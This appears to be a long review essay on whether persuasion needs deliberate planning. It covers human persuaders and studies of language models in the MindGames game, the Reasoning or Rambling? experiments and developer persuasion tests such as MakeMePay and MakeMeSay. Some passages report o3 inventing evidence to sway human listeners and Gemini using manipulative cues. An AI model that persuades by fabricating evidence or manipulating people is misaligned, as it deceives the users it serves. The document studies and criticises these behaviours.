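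British officers learn to plan an interview as the first step of their standard method, so the interviews combined preparation with skill on the spot. Alison and colleagues mostly rated the skill on the spot. An officer can decide in advance which topics to cover and what evidence to hold back, but not how to respond with empathy to a remark the suspect hasn't made yet.

### Working from a manual

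Alison and colleagues took their measures of rapport from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people with drinking problems and other habits they feel torn about. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client says, and draws out the client's own reasons for changing. The counsellor avoids arguing for change because arguing tends to make clients defend what they do now. The chatbot used a similar approach when it asked the warehouse worker why he had enrolled.

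Motivational interviewing works modestly well. Brad Lundahl and colleagues (2010) combined 119 studies and found an average benefit of 0.28 standard deviations over weak comparisons, such as a waiting list or a leaflet. The average benefit over other specific treatments was 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

Trials of motivational interviewing incidentally offer some evidence on whether it works better as a protocol or as a skill. Therapy trials often give counsellors a manual so that every client receives the same treatment. When Jennifer Hettema, Julie Steele and William Miller reviewed 72 trials in 2005, they found larger effects in those without a manual. Miller gave an example from one of his own trials, which found no benefit for drug users. Its manual told counsellors to end the session by drawing up a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready.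 Clients who weren't ready had been talking themselves into changing, but they began to back away when the counsellor pressed on.

This is some of the better evidence that a persuader has to respond to the listener as they go. But it compares trials that differed in many ways besides their manuals, and it doesn't show that the freer counsellors were planning. They may have been reacting to signs of reluctance that experience had taught them to notice. The comparison does suggest that a plan fixed in advance can do harm when it overrides what the listener has just said.

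### Deep canvassing and its ingredients

Political canvassing suggests the opposite. Most canvassers read out a short message and move on. Activists at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed a longer method, called deep canvassing, after Californian voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. A deep canvasser spends ten minutes or more at the door. They ask for the voter's opinion, listen without judging it, tell a personal story, and invite the voter to talk about their own experiences. The activists worked out the method over years of conversations, many of which they filmed and reviewed.

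*Science* retracted an early paper on deep canvassing, published in 2014, because its data were false. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped to expose the problems, then ran their own experiment with voters in South Florida. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) reported that a single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. They described the conversations as encouraging voters to take the perspective of others.

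Four years later they tested the method on a larger scale and began to test its parts separately. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places across the United States. In the first, some canvassers only gave voters arguments about unauthorised immigrants, which had no effect. Others had the same conversation but also exchanged stories with the voters without judging them, which shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. This small effect lasted at least four months.

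A later study, Kalla and Broockman's *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (2023), separated three parts of the exchange of stories: prompting voters to recall a similar experience of their own, asking them to talk about what someone they know has been through, and letting them hear about the experiences of someone from the group in question. Across three field studies, leaving out the first two did not weaken the effect, so hearing the story was enough. Kalla and Broockman call this "perspective-getting", a term Eyal and colleagues use differently. In Eyal's experiment, the person trying to understand someone gets that person's perspective by asking, whereas here the listener gets a perspective from the persuader's story.

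Many canvassers and psychologists believe that people become easier to persuade once they feel heard. *Listen for a change*, an experiment published in 2025, tested this idea. Professional canvassers talked to 1,485 people about unauthorised immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. The experiment randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change lasted for the five weeks of the study. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about the subject, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

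Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Harmony in Political Discourse*, that good listening made people more open to their political opponents without changing their political attitudes. Having something in common with the voter doesn't seem to matter much either. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) found no dependable advantage from it in eight experiments, reported in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*. In the mattress shops, salespeople judged customers of their own sex and ethnic group more accurately, but that accuracy may be less useful to a canvasser, who can't choose from a range of products to suit each person. Kalla told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that what matters is having "a really good story."

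The story is the part of a deep canvass that a canvasser can most easily prepare. Listening well and helping a voter find a parallel in their own life both require attention to that particular voter, but the researchers could remove these parts without making the conversations measurably less persuasive. In *Listen for a change*, whether a canvasser told the story was assigned at random, so it couldn't depend on their reading of the listener, and people still changed their minds. By the standard set out at the start, this is a clear case of persuasion without planning during the conversation, at least for the main decision of whether to tell the story. The researchers and activists had thought a great deal beforehand about what kind of story to tell.

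This evidence is limited because the experiment on listening took place in video calls that people had agreed to join, whereas someone on a doorstep who doesn't feel heard can shut the door. The experiment also didn't test whether canvassers could have gained more by using what they heard, for instance by choosing a different story for each listener.

Deep canvassing doesn't work equally well on every subject. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes* (2025) reports that it can build support for racial equity policies, although earlier attempts to talk about racism had commonly had no effect or backfired. According to The Assembly, the one experiment in which Broockman and Kalla found no effect was about abortion. A protocol developed for one issue may not suit another, so a persuader who can plan ought to have an advantage when the issue changes, but canvassers in these experiments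 didn't have the freedom to show it.

### Is intuition only old deliberation?

One could object that much of this is still deliberation. An experienced salesperson who judges a customer at a glance may once have had to think about every step, as a new driver thinks about changing gear. On this view, the quick judgement is a plan that practice has made automatic.

The objection is plausible for some of these skills. Salespeople with more years in the job judged customers more accurately at first sight, and a few could say what they had learned, for example that build and posture showed what a customer needed and could afford. Motivational interviewing and deep canvassing both began with people who thought hard about why conversations went wrong and then taught others what they had found.

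But practice doesn't have to involve deliberation. Someone who tries things more or less at random and repeats what works will also improve, as Ho and colleagues' Grace does when she picks up the phrase that makes Harold smile. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who started from opposing views of intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper that people develop reliable intuition where the situation offers regular cues and they get good feedback. They didn't require the skill to have been conscious first. Mimicry is the clearest counterexample to the idea that skills must start out conscious, since hardly anyone remembers learning to copy a friend's posture.

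Differences in feedback also help to explain why salespeople and canvassers look so different in these studies. A salesperson finds out within the hour whether the customer has bought a mattress, but a canvasser never learns what the voter thinks three months later. Without that feedback, neither intuition nor reflection can reliably identify what works. It took randomised experiments to show that the listening and the shared experiences added so little to the story's effect.

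Even where the objection is right that a persuader needed deliberation to acquire a skill, using the skill may no longer require it. A salesperson who deliberated about customers ten years ago may now react at a glance, and a con artist who has told the same lie two hundred times no longer has to work out what to say. This matters for anyone who hopes to catch manipulation by watching a persuader think, because that method depends on the thinking done at the time.

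### What doesn't carry over to language models

The distinction between human intuition and deliberation corresponds poorly to the distinction between a model that answers immediately and one that reasons in writing first. Salespeople develop intuition by dealing with their own customers, one at a time, and seeing whether each one buys. A model's immediate reply can draw on the planning of all the people whose writing it learned from, but the model may lack the feedback that made the salespeople good, unless its developers trained it on how listeners responded.

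The drawbacks of planning also differ between people and chatbots. Berger's speakers stumbled because they had to choose an argument while someone was looking at them. When a model reasons before it replies, the listener sees only a pause and then a fluent answer. So Berger's results give no reason to expect that complex plans make a chatbot less fluent. People also tend to repeat a failed message louder, but if they do this to save mental effort, as Berger thought, it gives no reason to expect the same of chatbots.

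A text conversation lacks much of what human persuaders use. It has no shop window and no posture to read or copy, though a chatbot can repeat a user's words as the Dutch waitress did. A canvasser can tell a true story about their own life, but a chatbot has no such life, so a personal story from it would be a deception, and would count as manipulation if the deception persuaded anyone. It can still tell someone else's story, and researchers have since prompted chatbots to use deep canvassing in this way.

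Eyal and colleagues' result applies only partly to AI models. Reasoning can't give a model facts about a listener that it has no way of knowing, just as imagining a partner's day couldn't give them to a husband or wife. But people who imagined their partner's day did no better than people who simply answered, and the same may not be true of models. A model that answers at once might miss something in a long conversation that it would find by reasoning. Studies of couples also can't show how often a model asks the listener questions without being told to.

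## Games in which the persuader must find out what the listener wants

To measure how often a model asks questions without being prompted, researchers can put it in a game it can't reliably win without asking. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced MindGames, the game mentioned earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* and used it to compare people with several language models. In 2026 the same team added three experiments with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. Two of these experiments had human listeners.

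### How the game works

The listener has to choose one of three proposals, such as three plans for a school's lunch menu. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three attributes, such as animal welfare, student choice and the school's budget, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine facts, and the listener knows five. The persuader has to get the listener to choose a particular proposal. Each player may like, dislike or not care about each attribute, and their preferences differ.

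The researchers used a computer to search for games in which the listener initially prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If the listener learned all four missing facts, it would switch to another proposal the persuader doesn't want. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts out of the four. The persuader can't win by saying everything, or by talking only about its own proposal.

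This invented game follows those rules:

| Proposal | Animal welfare | Student choice | School budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | raises (missing) | no effect | raises |
| B | raises (missing) | raises (missing) | lowers |
| C | lowers (missing) | raises | no effect |

The listener likes animal welfare and student choice and doesn't care about the budget. The persuader cares only about the budget, so it wants A. The listener adds a point if a proposal raises something it likes, subtracts a point if the proposal lowers it, and counts a missing fact as zero.

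| What the listener has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises animal welfare | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that C lowers animal welfare | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The first fact ties A with C, but this listener keeps its earlier choice in a tie. The persuader therefore also has to point out what C does to animals. It must then say nothing about B, which would suit the listener best.

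The persuader speaks first and has eight messages of up to 300 characters. In the original version, the listener is a bot that follows fixed rules. It accepts what the persuader says and answers truthfully when asked about its knowledge or preferences, but it never volunteers anything. Only facts about the proposals can change its choice. Another model, GPT-4o, reads each message to detect facts and questions, and the bot sends a stock reply.

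In the Revealed condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and likes, and could win with a single message. In the Hidden condition, it can see neither and has to ask. As in the tram example, asking gains the persuader nothing by itself. The persuader also has to ask early, because it can't take back a fact that turns out to help the wrong proposal.

A persuader might still win a Hidden game by luck. Moore and colleagues worked out the chances for one that states *n* facts at random and may repeat itself. To win, it has to state both of the right facts and neither of the two that help the rival proposal. The other five make no difference. The probability is

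(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never stating a harmful fact, and the factor in brackets is the chance that both of the right facts come up among the harmless ones. Their product is highest when the persuader states six facts, at about 7.5% (22% × 34%).

This is slightly strict, because in the invented game one fact about B would only bring it level with A, and a listener that had already chosen A would not switch. In the games against the bot, the researchers used a more generous 10% as their standard for chance. They also concede that a persuader could beat chance with a rule of thumb, so beating it doesn't prove planning.

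### Telling before asking

In the 2025 study, 124 people played about 200 games in each condition. In the Hidden condition, people won 29% of games, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, won about 18%, which wasn't reliably above 10%. In the Revealed condition, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%.

People asked far more questions than the models did. They asked about everything the bot knew and liked in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In Hidden, o1-preview stated an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People rarely won early, but they had won 20% of games by their third message and 29% by their eighth. The models' win rate was about the same after one message as after eight.

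The human result is less impressive than the comparison makes it sound. Some people won every game and others never won, which Moore and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of tracking up to seventeen pieces of information. It's also odd that people did no better in Revealed, since someone who plans around a listener's preferences should benefit from seeing them. The researchers suggest that people may have used the same approach in both conditions, or made poor use of the extra information. They also had to rerun the Revealed condition later because of an error, so the two sets of human games weren't played at the same time. The study shows that some people can ask what a listener wants and use the answers, but not that people usually plan this way.

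### What reasoning added

The 2025 paper also includes models without built-in reasoning. In Revealed, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 each won at most 20% of games, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 won about 70%, close to o1-preview. In Hidden, all the models scored about the same. Moore and colleagues attribute the gap in Revealed to reasoning, which is plausible because choosing the right two facts means comparing how three proposals would look to the listener after each possible disclosure.

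The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, though, because the models also differ in their training and, in some cases, their size. Every model also had instructions to begin each turn with up to 300 characters of written reasoning. GPT-4o and Llama therefore did a little reasoning, and o1-preview did that plus the much longer reasoning it does by default.

To find out why models failed in Hidden, the researchers then changed the instructions and ran 20 games with each version. No model won more often when given a hint that the persuader might want to ask questions. When o1-preview first read an example of a well-played game, it won 60% of the time. When it had to pick its moves from a menu that listed asking as an option, it won 80%, about as often as in Revealed. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. GPT-4o and Llama asked more questions in all the new versions, in some cases in every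 game, but won no more often.

With so few games these figures are rough, but they suggest that GPT-4o and Llama could fail to work out how to use the listener's answers even when they had them, while the reasoning models could use the answers but seldom asked for them. The menu solved the second problem by supplying part of the strategy, much as a script that tells canvassers to ask does. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is itself an essential part of theory of mind, and that a persuader who doesn't ask has a poor model of the listener. That may be right, but o1-preview's 80% suggests that it had at least some ability to plan around a listener's wishes.

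### From a bot to real people

In the first of the 2026 experiments, o3 played against the same bot, and the researchers compared o3 with the people from 2025. In the second, 152 new participants acted as persuaders or listeners. The listeners had assigned preferences, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and earned a dollar each time they chose the proposal that best suited those preferences. The third had 79 participants, and the listeners kept their own views, which the researchers estimated beforehand with a survey. The participants learned only afterwards whether they had been talking to a person or to o3.

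This table shows how often each persuader won, with the number of games in brackets:

| Listener | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| Bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| People playing a role | People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People with their own views | People | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
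| People with their own views | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

In the Hidden games, o3 did no better than chance when the listener was a bot. It did much better with human listeners, and in the Revealed games it clearly beat the human persuaders. In the Hidden games with human listeners, it led the human persuaders by 17 points and then by 6, but both leads could have been due to chance.

The persuaders also behaved differently with human listeners. These are the average numbers of questions and factual disclosures per game in Hidden:

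| Listener | People: questions | People: facts | o3: questions | o3: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People playing a role | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People with their own views | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Against the bot, o3 lost even though it asked nearly five questions a game, so a lack of questions can't be the whole explanation. It may also have asked them too late. In a sample conversation about AI policy, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't check how the bot felt about these effects until its fourth message, and by the time it learned that the bot disliked both, it had already stated facts that hurt its own case. In another sample, a person began by asking what the bot was choosing and what it disliked, then won by pointing out that proposal C would increase one of the things it disliked and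 A would decrease it.

### Messages that would not have moved the bot

Moore and colleagues also checked what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the same facts as the human listeners. In the Hidden games with role-playing listeners, o3 persuaded 51% of listeners and human persuaders persuaded 34%, but each would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. In the Revealed games, o3 would have persuaded the bot 17% of the time, and human persuaders never would have. When listeners had their own views, o3 persuaded 66% of them and human persuaders 45% across both conditions, but they would have persuaded the bot only 12% and 4% of the time, respectively.

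These estimates depend on GPT-4o detecting when a message states a fact. When a person checked 74 messages, GPT-4o had missed the disclosure in 8 of the 34 that contained one. The bot's true scores may therefore differ somewhat, but even double the 2% would be far below the rates at which people changed their minds.

The tie rule explains part of the gap. People playing a role made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games. In another 20% they chose differently, but their choice looked just as good on the information they had. So about half of the disagreements were over proposals of equal value, where a listener could do what the persuader wanted with no apparent loss. Persuading a listener in that position takes little understanding of the listener's mind, because the persuader only has to make its own preference clear.

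In the remaining 19% of games, the person's choice was better for them than the bot's would have been. Role-playing listeners never made a worse choice than the bot, so o3 wasn't winning by confusing them into bad decisions. But they seldom found the best option. Listeners could earn a dollar for each best choice, but their average bonus was nine cents, compared with 55 cents for persuaders.

People also revealed their preferences without being asked. A listener might show that they care about the environment by asking which proposal would do most for it. This would help o3 in Hidden, since it had done well against the bot when it could see the bot's preferences. Moore and colleagues point out that this can't be the full explanation, because if o3 had used what people volunteered to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot as well.

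The sample conversations suggest that o3 also won listeners over by inventing evidence. When one role-playing listener favoured a school menu with more choice, o3 replied that the extra options would waste 15 to 20% of the food, and the listener gave way. It told another listener that school dietitians had helped to draft its preferred plan. The game supplied neither claim. It told persuaders only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect each attribute. Invented evidence would not have changed the bot's scores, but using it to persuade someone is deception, so where this worked it was manipulation by the definition used here.

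Moore and colleagues describe o3's approach with human listeners as flooding the conversation with information, but their statistics give little support to the idea that this is why it won. After controlling for persuader type and message length, they found no measurable link between stating more facts and success in either experiment with people. In the role-playing experiment, longer messages were associated with less success. Much larger studies would be needed to tell whether the number of claims matters.

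### Persuasion without planning theory of mind

Moore and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion doesn't require planning theory of mind, because o3 persuades people without showing evidence of it. The claim that o3 shows no such evidence rests on the Hidden games against the bot, and the researchers list other reasons o3 might have lost them. It may have trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it has said, or GPT-4o may have misread its messages. The bot is also unusually unhelpful, which may put a model trained on ordinary conversation at a disadvantage. People who answer a question usually add something about what they want, and a model could learn a good deal from this without asking for it.

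The replay against the bot doesn't fully support the second half either. It can detect only one kind of plan, in which the persuader chooses facts to suit preferences that never change. A persuader who works out that a listener is worried about protein, and prepares an answer to that worry, gets no credit for it. o3 addressed this worry in one of the school menu conversations, but we can't determine from the messages alone whether it represented what the listener cared about or produced the usual answer to a common objection to meat-free meals.

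The findings do support the narrower conclusion that a persuader can win without drawing out a listener's preferences and then selecting the right facts. With role-playing listeners in Hidden, o3 asked one question every two or three games and still won half of them, almost always with facts that would not have persuaded the bot. The results for human persuaders also support it. Other people recruited in the same way had shown that they could win by asking, but those facing human listeners asked few questions and did about as well. Moore and colleagues suggest that planning around another mind takes effort, and that people save it for listeners they can't win over more easily.

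These results don't show that o3 persuades without deliberating. It is a reasoning model, so it reasoned before every reply in all three experiments and both conditions. The researchers didn't compare it with a version that answers at once, and they analysed its messages but not the reasoning behind them. Before telling the listener about food waste, o3 may have considered several arguments and chosen the one most likely to work on someone who wants more choice. That would be deliberative planning, even though it involved no questions and would have failed against the bot. The study shows that persuasion can work without one demanding kind of planning about minds, but it leaves open how much persuasion depends on deliberation.

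### Discarded games

The experiments with human listeners are small, mainly because the researchers discarded many games. They planned 200 games for each combination of persuader and condition but lowered this to 100 because too many participants dropped out. They also excluded any game in which the listener's first choice didn't match the stated or estimated preferences. This removed 182 of the 413 role-playing games and 224 of the 422 games in which listeners had their own views, in addition to about 50 unfinished games in each experiment.

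The rule was sensible, since a listener who starts out on the "wrong" proposal may have misread the instructions or may already agree with the persuader. The listener chose before the conversation, so the persuader can't have caused the choice. But the rule left very few games for o3 in the last experiment, removing 60 of its 83 completed Hidden games and 65 of its 83 Revealed games. Its 94% in the Revealed games is 17 wins out of 18. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 73% to almost 100%.

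The difference between o3's results in the two conditions was no longer statistically clear when the researchers put the excluded games back in. Without those games, the jump from 43% to 94% looks like evidence against the researchers' own conclusion, because it suggests that o3 used people's survey answers when it could see them and that knowing the listener's mind helps a good deal. o3's lead over human persuaders in Revealed held up with or without the excluded games. With them included, o3 also had a clear lead in Hidden when listeners had their own views.

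### Newer models and related games

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of MindGames with a model newer than o3, so its 6% result may be weak evidence of what current models can do. The closest follow-ups test parts of the same ability in other games.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can plant beliefs through actions instead of words. The model directs characters and objects between rooms so that each character ends up with a specified belief. To make Olivia think that a laptop is in the break room when it's really at reception, the model can send both to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop. GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals that involved a false belief, compared with 55% for people and 48% for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

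GPT-5 is evidently good at working out how to influence someone's beliefs when it knows how those beliefs form. The task resembles Revealed in that respect, because the characters go wherever the model sends them and believe whatever they see, so it has no hidden wishes to discover. The researchers allowed up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning at each step and didn't test the models without reasoning.

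GPT-5 may not always have succeeded by first working out what everyone believed. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about the characters' beliefs. GPT-5 completed 74 of the 440 false-belief tasks for which it got at least one of the matching questions wrong. The researchers can't say why, though they suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in which they have to act. They also found that the models' success varied more than people's when the setting changed, say from a hotel to a hospital, which may mean that the models rely more on associations between words.

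*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) studied disclosure using the economic theory of how a sender should reveal information to a listener who updates rationally. It found that larger models varied their messages in ways closer to the theory's predictions. But it inferred this from how similar the messages were to one another, and the listeners were also language models.

In a game without conversation, a newer model, GPT-5.4, shows something like the gap between Revealed and Hidden. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used repeated hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's choice and the hider by avoiding it. The opponents were programs that learned as they played, so the researchers knew exactly what each one believed. Telling GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed raised the share of its choices that were the best available from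 67% to 96%, across 54 decisions.

GPT-5.4 was much worse at inferring those beliefs from the opponent's past moves. Xie and colleagues asked it to write down what the opponent believed along with its forecast of the next move. Writing down the beliefs didn't reliably improve the forecasts, and the stated beliefs were less accurate than the same guess repeated every time. Like the people who imagined their partner's day, GPT-5.4 gained little from spelling out a mistaken view of someone else's mind. It also couldn't ask its opponent what it believed, as a MindGames persuader can.

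## Comparisons of models with and without reasoning

The MindGames results can't show how well o3 would have done without reasoning. In some other models, users can turn written reasoning, often called thinking, on or off. *Reasoning or Rambling?*, by Zhao and colleagues, tested three of these models as persuaders, both with and without reasoning. Few other studies test so directly whether reasoning helps a persuader, but the listeners in this one were also language models.

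### The same persuader with thinking on and off

Most of the experiments used MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions. For each listener, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly by itself. They gave the persuader a wrong answer, told it to assume this answer was true, and asked it to explain why. The listener read the explanation and answered again with a single letter. The persuasion rate is the share of questions on which the listener switched to the persuader's wrong answer.

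When the listener saw only the final message, turning on the persuader's thinking lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average persuasion rate by 8.7 percentage points. It had little effect on the other two models, lowering Qwen3-32B's rate by 2.4 points and raising Hunyuan-7B's by 1.7.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking may have introduced conflicting content into the messages. This is plausible because the persuader had to defend a wrong answer to an exam question, and a model that works through the question may notice the error. If this explanation is right, the result applies mainly to arguing for false claims. Thinking might help a persuader whose case is sound.

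The task also left little to plan, because the persuader sent one message to a listener it knew nothing about. Even if planning matters for persuasion, it should help least in that setting. The thinking may have been entirely about the exam question, not the listener. And the persuader that answered immediately still had to write an explanation, so it did some reasoning in the message itself.

General ability, as measured by a mathematics test, didn't help persuaders much either. Models that scored higher were harder to persuade but not clearly better at persuading.

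Opinions might give a persuader more scope than exam questions. The researchers also used 1,000 debatable claims, and for some pairs of models they measured the listener's support on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures below show how far the average listener moved towards full support, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way:

| Persuader | Listener: Qwen2.5-7B | Listener: Hunyuan, thinking | Listener: Hunyuan, not thinking |
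|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan, thinking | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hunyuan, not thinking | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Hunyuan persuaded equally well with and without thinking. But these listeners were so easy to persuade that they moved about nine-tenths of the way in either case, so thinking could not have helped much. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model many times larger, did slightly worse than Hunyuan with every listener.

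### Letting the listener see the thinking

Zhao and colleagues got a much larger effect by adding the persuader's thinking to the message, which raised the persuasion rate on the exam questions by about 21 points on average. The persuader had reasoned in both cases, so the gain shows how the extra text affected listeners, not whether reasoning produced a better argument.

To find out what in the text was persuasive, the researchers replaced the thinking with other material. They did this for one pair of models, with Hunyuan persuading Qwen2.5-7B:

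| What the listener saw besides the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own thinking | 65.8% |
| A meaningless filler symbol, repeated to the same length | 62.3% |
| Random pieces of text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Hunyuan's persuasion rate rose by 19.5 points when it showed its thinking, and by 16 points when it showed meaningless filler instead. The rate increased with the length of the filler, from 47.0% at 20 tokens to 67.8% at 1,000. Repeating the conclusion mattered less than it appears to from the table. The rate was already about 73% when the conclusion appeared once, surrounded by enough filler to match the average length of the real thinking, and it was no higher when the conclusion appeared ten times.

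The last row shows that content had some effect on the listener. Zhao and colleagues conclude that flawed or contradictory reasoning makes a message less persuasive. Gemini's thinking may instead have contained good reasons to reject the wrong answer, which would also make the message less persuasive. In one example the researchers examined, Qwen2.5-7B's final layer gave each word of the conclusion about 20 times as much weight as each word of the explanation. They note that such weights don't prove what caused the answer.

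In another experiment, Llama-3-8B changed DeepSeek-R1's opinion 10.9% of the time when it argued directly. The rate rose to 31.7% when Llama-3-8B's argument went through two other models, each arguing for the position it had come to hold. No model had planned the whole sequence. The gain was fragile, since the rate fell to 22.2% when the researchers swapped the two models in the middle and to 21.2% when they added a third. On exam questions, passing the argument along gave little or no advantage.

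### Listeners that think

Thinking helped listeners more than it helped persuaders. Turning it on in the listener lowered the persuasion rate on exam questions by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader's thinking was private and 10.4 points when it was visible. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step helped less.

The listener had already answered these questions correctly, so thinking could lead it back to the right answer. Thinking was less reliable with opinions. It made Hunyuan much harder for Qwen2.5-7B to persuade, but barely changed how far Hunyuan's opinions moved when another copy of Hunyuan tried to persuade it.

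A listener can also reason its way to the persuader's conclusion. In one example, the question asked about the animal source of most influenza pandemics. The persuader claimed that they come from humans, because a pandemic starts only once a virus has adapted to people. The listener went over this argument in its thinking, lost track of the question, and accepted the wrong answer.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* doesn't show that thinking protects listeners in general. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and Qwen3-32B judge sources with thinking on and off. All four scored sources with impossible statistics almost the same as sources with valid ones, and thinking didn't correct this.

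### Why people may respond differently

The effect of padding is one of the least likely of Zhao and colleagues' findings to hold for people. A person who received several hundred meaningless symbols after an argument would probably think the chatbot had broken. A language model processes the symbols as part of its input, and they may affect its answer in ways that have no human equivalent.

Models have also been poor substitutes for people in judging how persuasive ordinary arguments are. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic measured how far arguments shifted people's opinions, then tried using models to score the arguments instead. The models' scores didn't correlate well with the human results. Anthropic suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with any argument, or lack the social understanding to judge persuasion. Newer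 models may be better judges, but their scores need to be checked against human results each time.

Persuaders may also behave differently towards a simulated listener. When Akbulut and colleagues had a model play the user, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than with real people. In MindGames, o3 persuaded many people with facts that would not have persuaded the bot.

### Showing people an AI's reasoning

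*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment on how seeing an AI's thinking affects people. In it, 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each person judged 40 candidates, first alone and then again after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

For the first 20 candidates, the person and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the person also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI couldn't see this rating.

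The first group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. The second also saw a short version of its reasoning, and the third saw a longer version with three lines of thought that led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning shown | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
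| Agreed with the AI when the person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. As a result, they gained less from having that fact themselves. The long version of the reasoning raised agreement no more than the short one, whereas Zhao and colleagues' listener models became easier to persuade as the text grew longer.

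The result concerns how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people's trust in it. The experiment doesn't test whether planning makes an AI more persuasive, because the AI had finished reasoning before the groups were shown anything different, and it had reasoned about the candidates, not about how to influence the reader. People can find reasoning convincing even if the AI didn't produce it to convince them, so a developer that displays a model's thinking to make the model easier to check may also make users more inclined to agree with it.

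The hiring task was artificial, and the answer followed a fixed formula. Chen and colleagues note that experts making real decisions might trust their own knowledge more or be more impressed by reasoning that uses their field's language.

### OpenAI's early persuasion tests

Developers have also compared how persuasive models are with and without reasoning, though usually to decide whether a model was safe to release. OpenAI introduced three of the best-known tests, including ChangeMyView, which is named after a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters compared models' replies with replies from the forum. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini all beat the human reply roughly 80 to 90% of the time.

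The other two tests used models as listeners. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to hand over money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a particular word that the first model can't use itself. GPT-4.5, a large model without built-in reasoning, beat o1 and o3-mini at both.

GPT-4.5's win suggests that this kind of manipulation doesn't require built-in reasoning. But its lead over o3-mini doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because GPT-4.5 was newer and probably much larger, and reasoning might have improved its performance further.

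When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category of severe risk and said it would address persuasion by other means, such as its rules on political campaigning. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation alongside chemical, biological and cyber threats.

### A game that seems to reward planning

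MakeMeSay looks like a good test of planning because the persuader has to work out how to lead someone to say a particular word without making that aim obvious. To get them to say "umbrella", it might ask about a recent holiday, bring up the weather, and then ask what they packed.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, still uses the game. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the persuader loses if the other model guesses the word or still hasn't said it after 15 turns. The opponent was a version of Grok 3 Mini that doesn't reason. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4.1 with thinking won none.

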